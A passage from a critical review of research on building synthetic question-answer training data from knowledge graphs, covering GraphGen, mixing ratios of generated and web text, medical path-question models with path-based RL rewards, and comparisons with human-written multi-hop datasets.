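Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.9 to "yes" for "Lumen Labs acquired Vireo", but only 0.3 to "no" for "Lumen Labs did not acquire Vireo". The loss is about 0.65, compared with 0.05 for a student that gives 0.95 to the right answer both times. The first student's confidence is poorly calibrated, meaning it doesn't match how often its answers are right. GraphGen can prioritize facts with a high loss, gather related facts, and have the teacher write questions and answers for SFT.

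This assumes that every fact in the graph is true. A reversed triple can make a question look very hard, and it can also produce a high loss in a student model that has already learned the correct fact. GraphGen would then prioritize teaching the error.

Chen and colleagues compared GraphGen with five other generators: WRAP (which paraphrases documents), Genie, LongForm, SELF-QA and a version of EntiGraph adapted to their task. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered from memory, and its score measured how much its wording overlapped with the reference answers. GraphGen beat the best of the others by 1.08 points on questions about agriculture, 2.7 on medical questions and 4.73 on questions adapted from HotpotQA.

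These margins are weak evidence about the benefit of using a graph, because the datasets differed in many other ways. In the medical experiment, GraphGen produced about 54,000 examples averaging 658 tokens, while the adapted EntiGraph produced about 533,000 averaging 47 tokens. EntiGraph was designed to write long passages for continued pretraining, so this experiment is a poor test of the original method.

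The medical test also favours long answers, since its items average 518 tokens. Four of the five other generators wrote examples averaging fewer than 85 tokens. Students trained on these probably learned to answer briefly, which lowers their overlap with a long reference. This could explain why all five scored below the untrained model. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that these students lost the ability to connect documents, because each of their training examples came from a single passage.

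The evidence for choosing poorly known facts is somewhat better. The student already knew most of the facts in the graph, and training on less than 5% of the data, starting with the highest losses, gave most of the final performance. Training on the 30% with the highest losses also worked better than training on the 30% with the lowest. But it made little difference whether GraphGen chose related facts with high losses, with low losses or at random.

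Li and colleagues, who generated questions from Wikipedia, also found that the choice of facts matters when the amount of text is fixed. Random selection averaged 18.3% on their six factual tests, and choosing examples that were hard for the model to predict averaged 21.5%. Their own method, which uses the distances between question embeddings to control how widely the questions spread over different subjects, scored 22.8%. Performance was worst when the questions covered a narrow range of subjects.

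### How much generated text to mix with natural text

Researchers have also tested generated text in ordinary pretraining, where a model is trained from scratch on billions of tokens. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web pages and generated text. Some of the generated text rephrased web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers. The rest was new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

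| Generated share | Rephrased web pages | New textbook chapters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No better than web text alone | Clearly worse than web text alone |
| 67% | Better than web text alone | Worse than web text alone |
| 33% | Better than web text alone | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of clear prose was about 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% towards 30% as the models and datasets grew. For textbook chapters, it was often below 5% in the smaller runs. The 30% figure is approximate because the search included no shares between 20% and 50%, though the main experiments used 33%.

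Larger models didn't always produce better training text. Text rephrased by a model with 8 billion parameters worked better than text from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement, and its clear prose was less effective as training text.

The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad pages. The researchers also judged the models by how well they predicted held-out text, which may not reflect how well they answer questions. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), prediction kept improving with more generated text, but most question-answering scores peaked at about 75 billion generated tokens.

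That experiment used no outside teacher. A model trained on pairs of related documents learned to write one from the other, then generated new documents from the same collection. In larger runs of the same method, Yang puts the best share of generated text at about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) found that 30% worked best in a much smaller experiment.

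These studies support mixing generated and natural text, usually with well under half of it generated, but they don't give a ratio for teaching a small collection of documents. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns mostly from natural text, whereas in EntiGraph's training the facts came entirely from generated text, and web text was included to preserve what the model had already learned.

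## Training specialist models on path questions in medicine

Niraj Jha's group at Princeton University has trained medical models on path questions in a series of studies. The group used SFT alone in the first study, then added RL with a reward for using the facts on the path. In the latest study, it also repaired gaps in the student model's knowledge before RL.

### QwQ-Med and ICD-Bench

Dedhia and colleagues sampled their 24,000 questions from a graph that combines part of UMLS with DrugBank, a drug database. It has 9,958 nodes and 44,561 links. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning traces with the path in view. The student was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that already did well on medical exams. They trained three versions of it:

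| Version | Path lengths | Questions | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-Med-1 | 1 hop | 8,000 | 24 |
| QwQ-Med-2 | 1–2 hops | 16,000 | 12 |
| QwQ-Med-3 | 1–3 hops | 24,000 | 8 |

Each version saw 192,000 examples, counting repeats, so the training compute was about equal.

To test them, the researchers used the same pipeline to write ICD-Bench, named after the International Classification of Diseases. It has 3,675 questions, with 245 in each of 15 disease categories. Each category has 100 two-hop, 100 three-hop, 30 four-hop and 15 five-hop questions. The researchers removed training questions that had the same full path as a test question or very similar wording, but allowed partial overlaps between paths.

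The trained models beat the open models, including the original QwQ, by 10 to 20 points on ICD-Bench. QwQ-Med-3 was usually the best of the three, and it also beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison was uneven because the trained models could answer each question up to 16 times and take a majority vote, while o3 and Gemini had one attempt. On other medical tests, voting raised QwQ-Med-3's score by 2 to 3 points, so it could explain a narrow lead but probably not a wide one. The larger problem is that the trained models had trained on thousands of questions by the same writer as the ICD-Bench questions.

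The gains were largest on the hardest questions. Dedhia and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the original QwQ solved them in 16 attempts. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) reports that the original QwQ scored near zero on the hardest level, while QwQ-Med-3 scored 49.7%.

Part of this pattern comes from the sorting. QwQ's score had almost no room to rise on the easiest questions and could only rise on the hardest, so any model that made different mistakes would seem to gain most on the hardest ones. Some questions on the hardest level may also have wrong answer keys that the student had learned to match. But the other models also scored lowest on this level, so it does contain some truly difficult questions.

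### Depth, breadth and number of examples

QwQ-Med-3 was trained on longer paths than QwQ-Med-1, but also on more facts and three times as many questions. Dedhia and colleagues tried to separate these effects by training new models on 8,000 questions each, again with equal compute. Three-hop questions worked better than one-hop questions, and an even mix of one, two and three hops worked better still. Increasing the mix to 24,000 questions helped further, but less than lengthening the paths had.

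The best mix of path lengths depended on the difficulty of the test questions. Training only on three-hop paths beat the even mix on the hardest questions. On easy questions, it did slightly worse than training on one-hop paths.

The three-hop experiment may have changed diversity as well as depth, although the researchers describe diversity as constant. 8,000 three-hop paths can contain up to 24,000 different triples, whereas 8,000 one-hop paths contain at most 8,000. The student may have done better because it saw more facts, rather than because it practised combining them. A fairer comparison would train another student on one-hop questions about every triple in the three-hop paths.

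### Scores on other medical tests

Dedhia and colleagues also ran four external benchmarks. MedQA's questions come from US medical licensing exams, and MedMCQA's come from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA contains questions about research abstracts, and MMLU-Med is the medical part of a general knowledge test.

| Benchmark | QwQ, one attempt | QwQ-Med-3, one attempt | QwQ, voting | QwQ-Med-3, voting |
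|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.6% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| PubMedQA | 71.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| MedMCQA | 69.3% | 71.0% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| MMLU-Med | 90.5% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| Average | 79.1% | 80.1% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

Training raised the average score by 1.0 point with one attempt and 0.4 points with voting, and it lowered the MedQA score in both cases. The five-point gain on PubMedQA almost disappeared with voting. These average gains are much smaller than the 10 to 20 points on ICD-Bench, so most of that advantage did not carry over to questions from other sources.

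Dedhia and colleagues argue that the external benchmarks mainly test recall, while ICD-Bench tests reasoning. This is hard to accept for MedQA, because many of its questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. The instructions for writing ICD-Bench questions specify much the same format, a medical exam question with a short patient case.

The researchers' own tables give another reason to doubt that QwQ-Med-3 reasons better about medicine than o3. They list MedQA scores of 92.7% for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, and 87.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the training questions. Those scores come from another study, so the test conditions may differ. Still, if QwQ-Med-3 were the better reasoner, its score on this licensing exam, seven points below o3-mini's, would be surprising.

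### Rewarding the facts on a path

Kansal and Jha kept the questions and the test but added RL. They argue that a reward for correct answers alone doesn't teach a model to combine facts, so they also give credit for mentioning the things on the path:

reward = answer reward + path reward

answer reward = 0.1 if correct, −1 if wrong

path reward = the smaller of 1.5 and (1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × b)

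Coverage is the share of the words in the path's entity names that also occur in the student's reasoning. The value of b is 1 if at least two of those words occur and 0 otherwise. A further factor reduces the path reward if the reasoning is repetitive. The student's input does not include the path, so the student has to produce the words itself.

The path from Ada Novak to Lumen Labs to Vireo to detectors has six such words. Three attempts at the question might earn these rewards:

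| Attempt | Answer reward | Path reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mentions all six words | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Wrong, mentions all six words | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, mentions none of them | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A wrong answer can therefore receive a higher reward than a correct one. The reward also doesn't depend on the relations between entities, so reasoning that says Vireo acquired Lumen Labs gets full credit for the path even though Lumen Labs acquired Vireo.

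In their neuroscience study, Stephen and Jha fixed the first problem by giving the path reward only when the answer was correct. They also penalised very long responses, because a model can include more path words by padding its reasoning.

### How much the path reward adds

Kansal and Jha used 24,660 questions of one to three hops, with 19,660 for SFT and 5,000 for RL. They first compared rewards on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

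| Training | ICD-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.98% |
| SFT only | 70.86% |
| SFT, then RL with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong | 79.46% |
| SFT, then RL with 0.1 for correct and −1 for wrong | 79.54% |
| SFT, then RL with the path reward only | 79.29% |
| SFT, then RL with the path reward plus 1 or 0 | 68.03% |
| SFT, then RL with the path reward plus 0.1 or −1 | 82.20% |

RL that rewarded only correct answers raised the score by 8.6 points over SFT. Adding the path reward brought the total gain to 11.3 points, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the path reward.

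Even the remaining 2.7 points are uncertain. Kansal and Jha list only two attempts per question in their settings. With two attempts, the GRPO formula gives the attempt with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however much the rewards differ.

This explains why the two rewards for correct answers alone gave almost the same score. But it also means the last two rows should be similar. Changing the answer reward from 1 for correct and 0 for wrong to 0.1 and −1 increases the gap between them from 1 to 1.1. That changes how a correct and a wrong attempt rank only when the wrong attempt's path reward is higher by between 1 and 1.1, which should be rare.

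Yet the scores differ by 14 points. If the other settings were the same, either the training is very unstable or one of the figures is wrong. The score of 68.03% also appears in another table for a different reward, so it could be a copying error. If the training is unstable, a lead of 2.7 points from single runs is weak evidence about the path reward's effect.

When Kansal and Jha skipped SFT, adding the path reward to the reward for correct answers lowered scores by 1.8 to 3.3 points in runs with 5,000, 10,000 and 24,660 questions. None of these runs matched SFT, which suggests that a model of this size needs SFT before RL on this material.

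### Questions with longer paths than in training

The main experiment used Qwen3-14B. The model scored 75.95% on ICD-Bench after SFT on all the questions, and 83.62% after SFT followed by RL with both rewards. RL added 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although the training questions had at most three hops. The model trained with RL scored 89.3% on the five-hop questions, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

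Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts. The gain on five-hop questions is too large to be chance, even with only 225 of them. But they trained no 14-billion-parameter model with RL that rewarded only correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the path reward caused the gain.

It is also doubtful that the five-hop questions need five facts. The model did better on them than on the test as a whole, and Dedhia and colleagues found no meaningful link between path length and the original QwQ's success rate.

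One published five-hop question is about a 17-year-old with a bone cancer who needs help with nutrition and muscle mass during chemotherapy. The correct option is the risk that anabolic steroids pose to a pregnancy. The path includes brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but neither appears in the question or in the model's correct response. Answering the question requires little more than the last link in the path, between pregnancy and a steroid.

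Only 1% of the test questions share a chain of three triples with a training question, so memorising paths doesn't explain the high scores. The model scored 82.0% on questions that share no triple with the training set, so it didn't need to have seen the particular facts. It could still have learned the question writer's habits, which are the same in the training and test questions. Kansal and Jha report no external benchmark, so it is unknown whether RL would also have improved the MedQA score.

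With 16 votes each, the 14-billion-parameter model also beat the larger QwQ-Med-3 on the hardest level, 59.1% to 49.7%, and was within about 2.5 points of it on the others. The two started from different models, so the difference isn't only due to RL.

### Supporting triples from the same passage

Fonseka and Jha moved from UMLS to graphs extracted from text with GraphMERT. They used about 6,000 triples for each of two diseases, gastroparesis and diabetes, and tested whether the teacher writes more useful questions when it is given more than the target fact.

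For each main triple, a program collects the other triples from the same passage and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.65 as supporting triples. For example, the triple linking delayed gastric emptying to gastroparesis is paired with one linking gastroparesis to nerve damage. The teacher's question describes a man with diabetes, nausea and weight loss and asks which finding would confirm the diagnosis. The answer is slow emptying on a scan, and one distractor is damage to the vagus nerve. That distractor probably came from the supporting triple, but the answer depends on the main triple.

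For each disease, Fonseka and Jha trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on questions written from the main triples alone and another on questions written with supporting triples. SFT used one question for every triple in the graph, so each model saw all the facts it would later have to combine. A second set of one-hop questions tested which facts each model had learned.

### Repairing one-hop failures

The students got 96% to 98% of these one-hop questions right. Fonseka and Jha wanted to fix the remaining failures before RL, because an unknown fact can spoil every longer path that includes it. Their procedure has five steps:

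1. A judge model examines each failed question. It removes invalid triples, has bad questions rewritten, and classifies the rest as missing knowledge.
2. The teacher writes new questions about the missing facts, and the student trains on them.
3. The student takes the one-hop test again. Facts that it has newly forgotten get three new questions each, those that it loses again get five, and those that it keeps failing get seven.
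4. If a fact still fails after three rounds of repair, a second judge reviews it. The judge can remove the triple as invalid, ask for a new question, or label it "valid but unlearnable", which also removes it from the test.
5. The process continues until the student gets every remaining question right.

This took nine or ten rounds. The final score of 100% applies only to the questions that were left:

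| Graph and training questions | One-hop score before repair | Questions removed | Final score if removed questions count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroparesis, main triples only | 97.3% | 75 | 98.8% |
| Gastroparesis, with supporting triples | 96.0% | 96 | 98.4% |
| Diabetes, main triples only | 97.7% | 61 | 99.0% |
| Diabetes, with supporting triples | 96.9% | 93 | 98.4% |

The last column is somewhat harsh, since a student shouldn't have to learn a false triple. But the second judge considered the fact valid in 129 of the 325 removals. One such fact was that dyspepsia, or indigestion, occurs in the stomach. A 14-billion-parameter model has surely learned this, so the question was probably at fault. The second judge reviewed only the triple if the first judge had already approved the question.

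The 100% also comes from the same one-hop test used to choose which facts to repair and when to stop, so some of the final successes may be luck or adaptation to those particular questions.

### Results for each combination

RL then used about 5,500 one- and two-hop questions for each student. In early trials, two-hop questions alone had made the model forget individual facts. The reward was Kansal and Jha's, but with path credit only for correct answers. The table gives accuracy on 8,000 questions of each length, written without supporting triples:

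| Student | Gastroparesis, 3 / 4 / 5 hops | Diabetes, 3 / 4 / 5 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.0 / 89.1 / 87.0% | 89.0 / 86.1 / 81.2% |
| **Trained on main triples only** | | |
| SFT | 95.3 / 91.4 / 89.8% | 95.6 / 93.0 / 89.8% |
| SFT, RL | 95.5 / 92.6 / 90.0% | 95.7 / 93.6 / 90.6% |
| SFT, repair | 96.2 / 92.4 / 90.9% | 96.7 / 94.1 / 91.5% |
| SFT, repair, RL | 97.9 / 94.3 / 92.5% | 98.9 / 96.5 / 92.8% |
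| **Trained with supporting triples** | | |
| SFT | 97.3 / 93.6 / 92.0% | 97.1 / 95.7 / 91.9% |
| SFT, RL | 97.8 / 94.4 / 92.1% | 97.1 / 95.9 / 91.1% |
| SFT, repair | 97.4 / 93.7 / 92.1% | 97.4 / 95.9 / 92.9% |
| SFT, repair, RL | 98.9 / 95.6 / 94.2% | 99.0 / 97.5 / 94.1% |

Supporting triples raised the average after SFT by 2.1 points. The test questions were written without supporting triples, so the gain wasn't just due to the test resembling the training data. On a second test whose questions used supporting triples, the ranking was similar, and the full combination again scored highest, at 93% to 99%.

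RL added only 0.1 to 0.5 points on average without repair, but 1.6 to 1.9 after it. Fonseka and Jha conclude that RL works better once the student reliably knows the individual facts. But repair also gave the students nine or ten extra rounds of SFT, which could also explain the difference. Giving an unrepaired student the same number of extra questions about randomly chosen triples would test this. If RL then helped that student just as much, the extra training would be responsible, not the choice of facts.

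The untrained model's scores raise doubts about the test. If five-hop questions needed all five facts, and a model guessed among the four options whenever it lacked one, the model would have to recall each fact about 96% of the time to score 87%. That is about as well as the students recalled the facts after training on all of them. More likely, many of the questions have shortcuts, despite instructions to the teacher to avoid them.

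### Shuffling the answer options

A model can also score well by preferring certain answer positions. Kansal and Jha tested this by reordering the wrong options while leaving the correct one in place, and their 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 83.62% to 82.45%. Fonseka and Jha used a stricter test that moves all four options, and most scores changed by less than one point on average. The largest average drop was 1.35 points, for the diabetes student trained with supporting triples and RL but no repair.

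Fonseka and Jha take this as a sign that the gains come mainly from better reasoning. But some of the gains are only one or two points, so small changes matter. On the test in the table above, the average benefit of RL after repair fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points for students trained on main triples alone, and from 1.6 to 1.0 for those trained with supporting triples. For gastroparesis, it fell from about 1.8 points to about half a point in both cases. The benefit of supporting triples after SFT also fell, from 2.1 points to a little over 1.

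These figures come from one random shuffle and one training run per student, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But they suggest that a good part of the small gains from RL and supporting triples depended on the original order of the options. Fonseka and Jha did not use an external benchmark either, so they did not test whether the remaining gains would carry over to medical questions from another source.

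## Generated questions compared with human-written ones

The medical studies compare models trained on different kinds of generated data, so they don't show whether human-written questions would have worked as well. Testing this is hard because the best-known "human" datasets contain very different amounts of human writing.

### Where the standard questions come from

| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Training questions |
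|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers, each looking at a pair of linked Wikipedia articles | 90,447 |
| MuSiQue | People wrote the single-hop questions, a program paired them up, and workers wrote the final wording | 19,938 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | A program, from Wikidata triples and templates | 167,454 |

The training-set sizes come from *IterCOMP* (2026). Papers often treat all three datasets as human data, as *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. But an older program generated the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, so a pipeline that beats them hasn't been shown to beat human-written questions.

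The human-written questions also mostly have few hops. HotpotQA's questions have two. Iratni (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted 14,376 two-hop questions in MuSiQue's training set, 4,387 with three hops and only 1,175 with four. A program can generate any number of four-hop questions, although some may not need all four hops.

Shen and colleagues compared the quality of generated and existing questions. Their pipeline finds two Wikipedia articles that share an entity and has a model write a question that connects them. Five model judges rated samples of 500 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.27, while similar questions in HotpotQA averaged 4.23 and those in MuSiQue 3.78. The judges also classed 96.4% of the generated questions as truly multi-hop, compared with 92.8% for HotpotQA and 91.2% for MuSiQue.

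These ratings probably reflect fluent writing more than the need to combine facts. MuSiQue came last, although its questions were filtered for shortcuts much more strictly than HotpotQA's. Min and colleagues counted only 27% of linked HotpotQA questions as needing several hops. In a check of paired questions, people agreed with 94% of the judges' rankings, but people can also prefer a well-written question that has a shortcut. Training a model on the questions is a better test of their value as training data.

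### Training on invented worlds

Kabra and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether training on questions that contain no human writing and no real facts could improve scores on the standard benchmarks. Their main source of questions was PhantomWiki, which creates a small world of fictional people and generates a short encyclopedia-style article about each person's family, friends, job and hobbies.

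PhantomWiki writes questions with a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences. A question can start as "Who is the friend of ___?" The gap can hold a name, a description such as "the person whose hobby is chess", or another relation with its own gap, which adds a hop. A logic program then searches the world's facts for every correct answer. No language model takes part, so the answers can't contain a teacher model's errors.

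Kabra and colleagues generated 34 worlds of 25 people, with 330 questions each. They limited the relations to friends and immediate family and left out counting questions, so that a question of difficulty five requires reading exactly five articles. Difficulties ranged from one to nine. They trained on about 10,000 questions from 31 of the worlds and tested on the other three.

During RL, the student received all 25 articles, some worked examples and a question. Some questions have several answers, so the reward was an F1 score, which gives credit for a partly correct list. The researchers also trained separate students on 10,000 questions from each of three other generators, which produce arithmetic word problems, questions about how two people in a family tree are related, and puzzles about who is lying.

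The five external tests were HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, the real-world questions from SynthWorlds, and CofCA, which rewrites questions from the first three so that remembered facts no longer help. Each test used 500 questions, and each prompt contained the necessary passages along with distractors.

The four smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, generally improved. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, gained 56% to 131%, but it started with low F1 scores of 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue. A 56% rise from 0.36 gives 0.56, and a 131% rise from 0.14 gives only 0.32.

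The model's scores kept rising as it trained on more questions, and its reasoning on MuSiQue contained more of the correct intermediate answers. It also improved on invented questions that were harder than any in its training set. These results suggest that it was learning to follow a chain of facts. But that skill doesn't seem to require training on chains of facts, because training on arithmetic problems and logic puzzles helped too.

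Transfer was less consistent for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did well before training. They may have had less to learn, but memory limits also forced the researchers to cut the number of attempts per question from 16 to eight for Qwen3-4B and four for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With right-or-wrong rewards, a question that a model answers correctly 80% of the time gives no learning signal in 41% of groups of four attempts, compared with 3% of groups of 16. The experiment therefore can't show whether larger models gain little from training on invented worlds.

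### How much was only formatting?

Kabra and colleagues ran a control in which the reward depended only on putting the answer inside the required tags. The table gives F1 scores before and after this training.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.27 → 0.26 |
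| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.20 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA rose from 0.02 to 0.43 after training that did not reward correct answers. The model could evidently answer many of the questions already, but a program that looked for answer tags couldn't find its answers. Without this control, the whole rise would have looked like better reasoning.

The researchers conclude that formatting explains none of the other three models' gains. This is convincing for Qwen3-0.6B, whose scores barely moved, but less so for Qwen3-1.7B, which gained five points on HotpotQA from the format reward alone.

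A second control compared RL with SFT on the arithmetic problems, which come with written solutions:

| Model | Test | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Arithmetic, accuracy | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA, F1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Arithmetic, accuracy | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA, F1 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Both methods taught arithmetic, but RL helped much more on HotpotQA. Kabra and colleagues say that SFT brought no improvement there. The smaller model gained about four points with SFT, but with 500 questions that could be chance. RL probably helped more because it lets the student keep its own way of reasoning, while SFT trains it to copy the wording of rule-written solutions.

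Together, the two controls weaken the case that Qwen3-1.7B learned a transferable skill. Arithmetic RL raised its HotpotQA score to 0.67, but the format reward alone raised it to 0.64, and a gap of about three points is within the noise. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 0.48 with arithmetic RL and 0.38 with the format reward alone.

### Real training questions in equal numbers

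Kabra and colleagues also trained the students on 10,000 questions from the training set of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue, with the same RL settings. These students did better than the ones trained on PhantomWiki. On each of the three benchmarks, the students trained on that benchmark's own training set did best.

Kabra and colleagues attribute this to the richer language of real questions, but similarity to the test could explain all three results. 2WikiMultihopQA's questions also come from templates, yet training on them still worked best for its own test. HotpotQA's training questions use the same kind of Wikipedia paragraphs, have the same typical answers and require the same number of hops as its test questions, whereas PhantomWiki's questions are about family trees.

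### Adding generated questions to a human set

In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) used MuSiQue to test whether generated questions add anything when human-written ones are already available. They had a teacher model write new questions from MuSiQue's documents, without building a graph. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could make up to five searches per question and read five passages from each.

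They first trained the student on all of MuSiQue's training questions and then had it answer each one five times. They ranked the questions by

score = mean F1 − variance of F1

| F1 in five attempts | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

A question that the student gets right once in five attempts therefore ranks as low as one it never gets right. The last two rows have the same mean, but subtracting the variance puts the question with erratic results well below the other. The 10,000 questions with the lowest scores became the starting points for new ones.

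For each of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the supporting documents and wrote a different question about them. It then answered the new question twice, once from the correct documents and once from the top 40 results of a simple keyword search. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers largely agreed, which suggests that the student's search tool could find the evidence.

The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly on a single attempt. Search-R1 is an earlier RL method for search. The researchers trained all three students on MuSiQue for 600 steps.

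| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | CofCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 25.4% | 29.8% | 33.8% | 18.4% |
| New RL method | 31.7% | 44.1% | 47.5% | 35.8% |
| New RL method and generated questions | 34.5% | 48.3% | 51.9% | 45.5% |

The generated questions added 2.8 points on MuSiQue and 4.2 to 9.7 points on the other tests. On HotpotQA, the generated questions added 4.2 points and the changes to the RL method added 14.3. One of those changes rewarded the student for finding the right documents as well as for giving the right answer.

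The number of steps was equal, so the student given generated questions didn't train for longer, but it did see more varied questions. In 600 steps with batches of 256, the student without them went through MuSiQue's 19,938 questions between 1.5 and eight times, depending on whether the batch size counts attempts or questions. New human-written questions, for example from HotpotQA, might have helped just as much.

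Training on the generated questions alone produced no progress, possibly because they were too hard. They came from documents on which a student model had failed even after training on all of MuSiQue, so an untrained student may have failed nearly every time and had few correct answers to learn from. The human-written set supplied the easier questions. Goel and colleagues also found that skipping the answer check lowered scores and that starting from random questions made training unstable after about 300 steps.

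### Two studies without a human-written comparison

In *Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a knowledge graph to make questions about very long texts. They extracted triples from Wikipedia articles with KGGen and sampled paths of two to 30 hops whose facts were spread over many documents. After blurring names and dates, a teacher model turned the paths into 14,577 questions. A 4-billion-parameter model tried each question eight times, and the researchers kept the 2,012 that it answered correctly in 25% to 75% of attempts.

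They compared the untrained model, ordinary RL with GRPO, and their own version of RL, LongPAS. In ordinary RL, a wrong final answer lowers the probability of every step that led to it, including the correct ones. LongPAS uses the path behind the question to reduce this penalty:

new advantage = old advantage × (1 − v × s)

This applies only to wrong attempts. The value of v is 1 if a judge model finds the step in a reference solution based on the path and 0 otherwise, and s is the step's similarity to that solution. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, a step with v = 1 and s = 0.8 gets an advantage of −0.12.

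The table gives scores for the untrained model, then GRPO, then LongPAS. FRAMES has 824 questions that each draw on two to 15 Wikipedia articles, and LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on long texts. The last column gives the average score on versions of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

| Model | FRAMES | LongBench v2 | Multi-hop average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.8 / 56.0 / 60.6% | 27.9 / 28.9 / 29.6% | 42.1 / 61.5 / 69.3% |
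| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 46.8 / 60.9 / 64.9% | 37.3 / 42.1 / 42.9% | 53.2 / 69.3 / 72.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.8 / 62.7 / 64.8% | 40.5 / 41.8 / 42.3% | 70.3 / 69.5 / 72.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 69.7 / 69.7 / 71.8% | 48.3 / 44.5 / 54.3% | 74.9 / 75.0 / 76.5% |

With ordinary RL, the two instruction-following models gained about 14 points on FRAMES, while the two "thinking" models, which had already learned to reason at length, gained two points or nothing. This would make sense if the training mostly taught the instruction-following models to write out longer reasoning. Any set of hard questions might do that, including human-written ones, but Peng and colleagues compared the trained models only with the same models before training.

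The scoring may also have inflated the gains. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded answers during training and on every test except LongBench v2, which is multiple choice. The gains on LongBench v2 were much smaller, and the largest model's score there fell by almost four points with ordinary RL.

The stronger result comes from using the path. With the same questions, LongPAS beat GRPO on FRAMES by 2.0 to 4.8 points for all six models in the study. Having the path is an advantage of generated data, as most human-written questions don't come with a list of the facts needed to answer them. MuSiQue is an exception because each of its questions comes with simpler sub-questions and their answers.

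SFT again transferred badly. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's FRAMES score to 55.1% but lowered its LongBench v2 score from 37.3% to 31.4%.

The gains were far larger for Omne-R1, which Liu and colleagues trained to look up facts in graphs from 20 domains. One of its tools finds entities similar to a search phrase, and the other lists an entity's neighbours. It can use them up to seven times per question. The untrained Qwen3-14B, given the same tools, scored 34.9% on questions with one or two hops and 15.6% on those with three or more. SFT raised these scores to 94.1% and 68.4%, and subsequent RL left them almost unchanged, at 94.0% and 69.3%.

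The same pipeline generated the training data and all the test questions, and a correct answer had to match a node's name exactly. The untrained model's scores therefore probably understate how many questions it could answer. On the longer questions, it scored 15.6% with tools under exact matching, but 26.3% without tools when a more lenient model judged the answers. Omne-R1 learned to use the tools and return exact node names, but it is unknown whether it would also do better on questions written by people. The teacher's instructions for the shorter questions did include some human-written examples from HotpotQA.

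### Replacing human examples one share at a time

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the number of training examples fixed and gradually replaced human-written examples with generated ones. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the replacements from the same texts, without a graph, and they trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting data.

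Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with generated ones usually lowered scores only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered them sharply. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably raised scores above those from generated data alone. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the examples.

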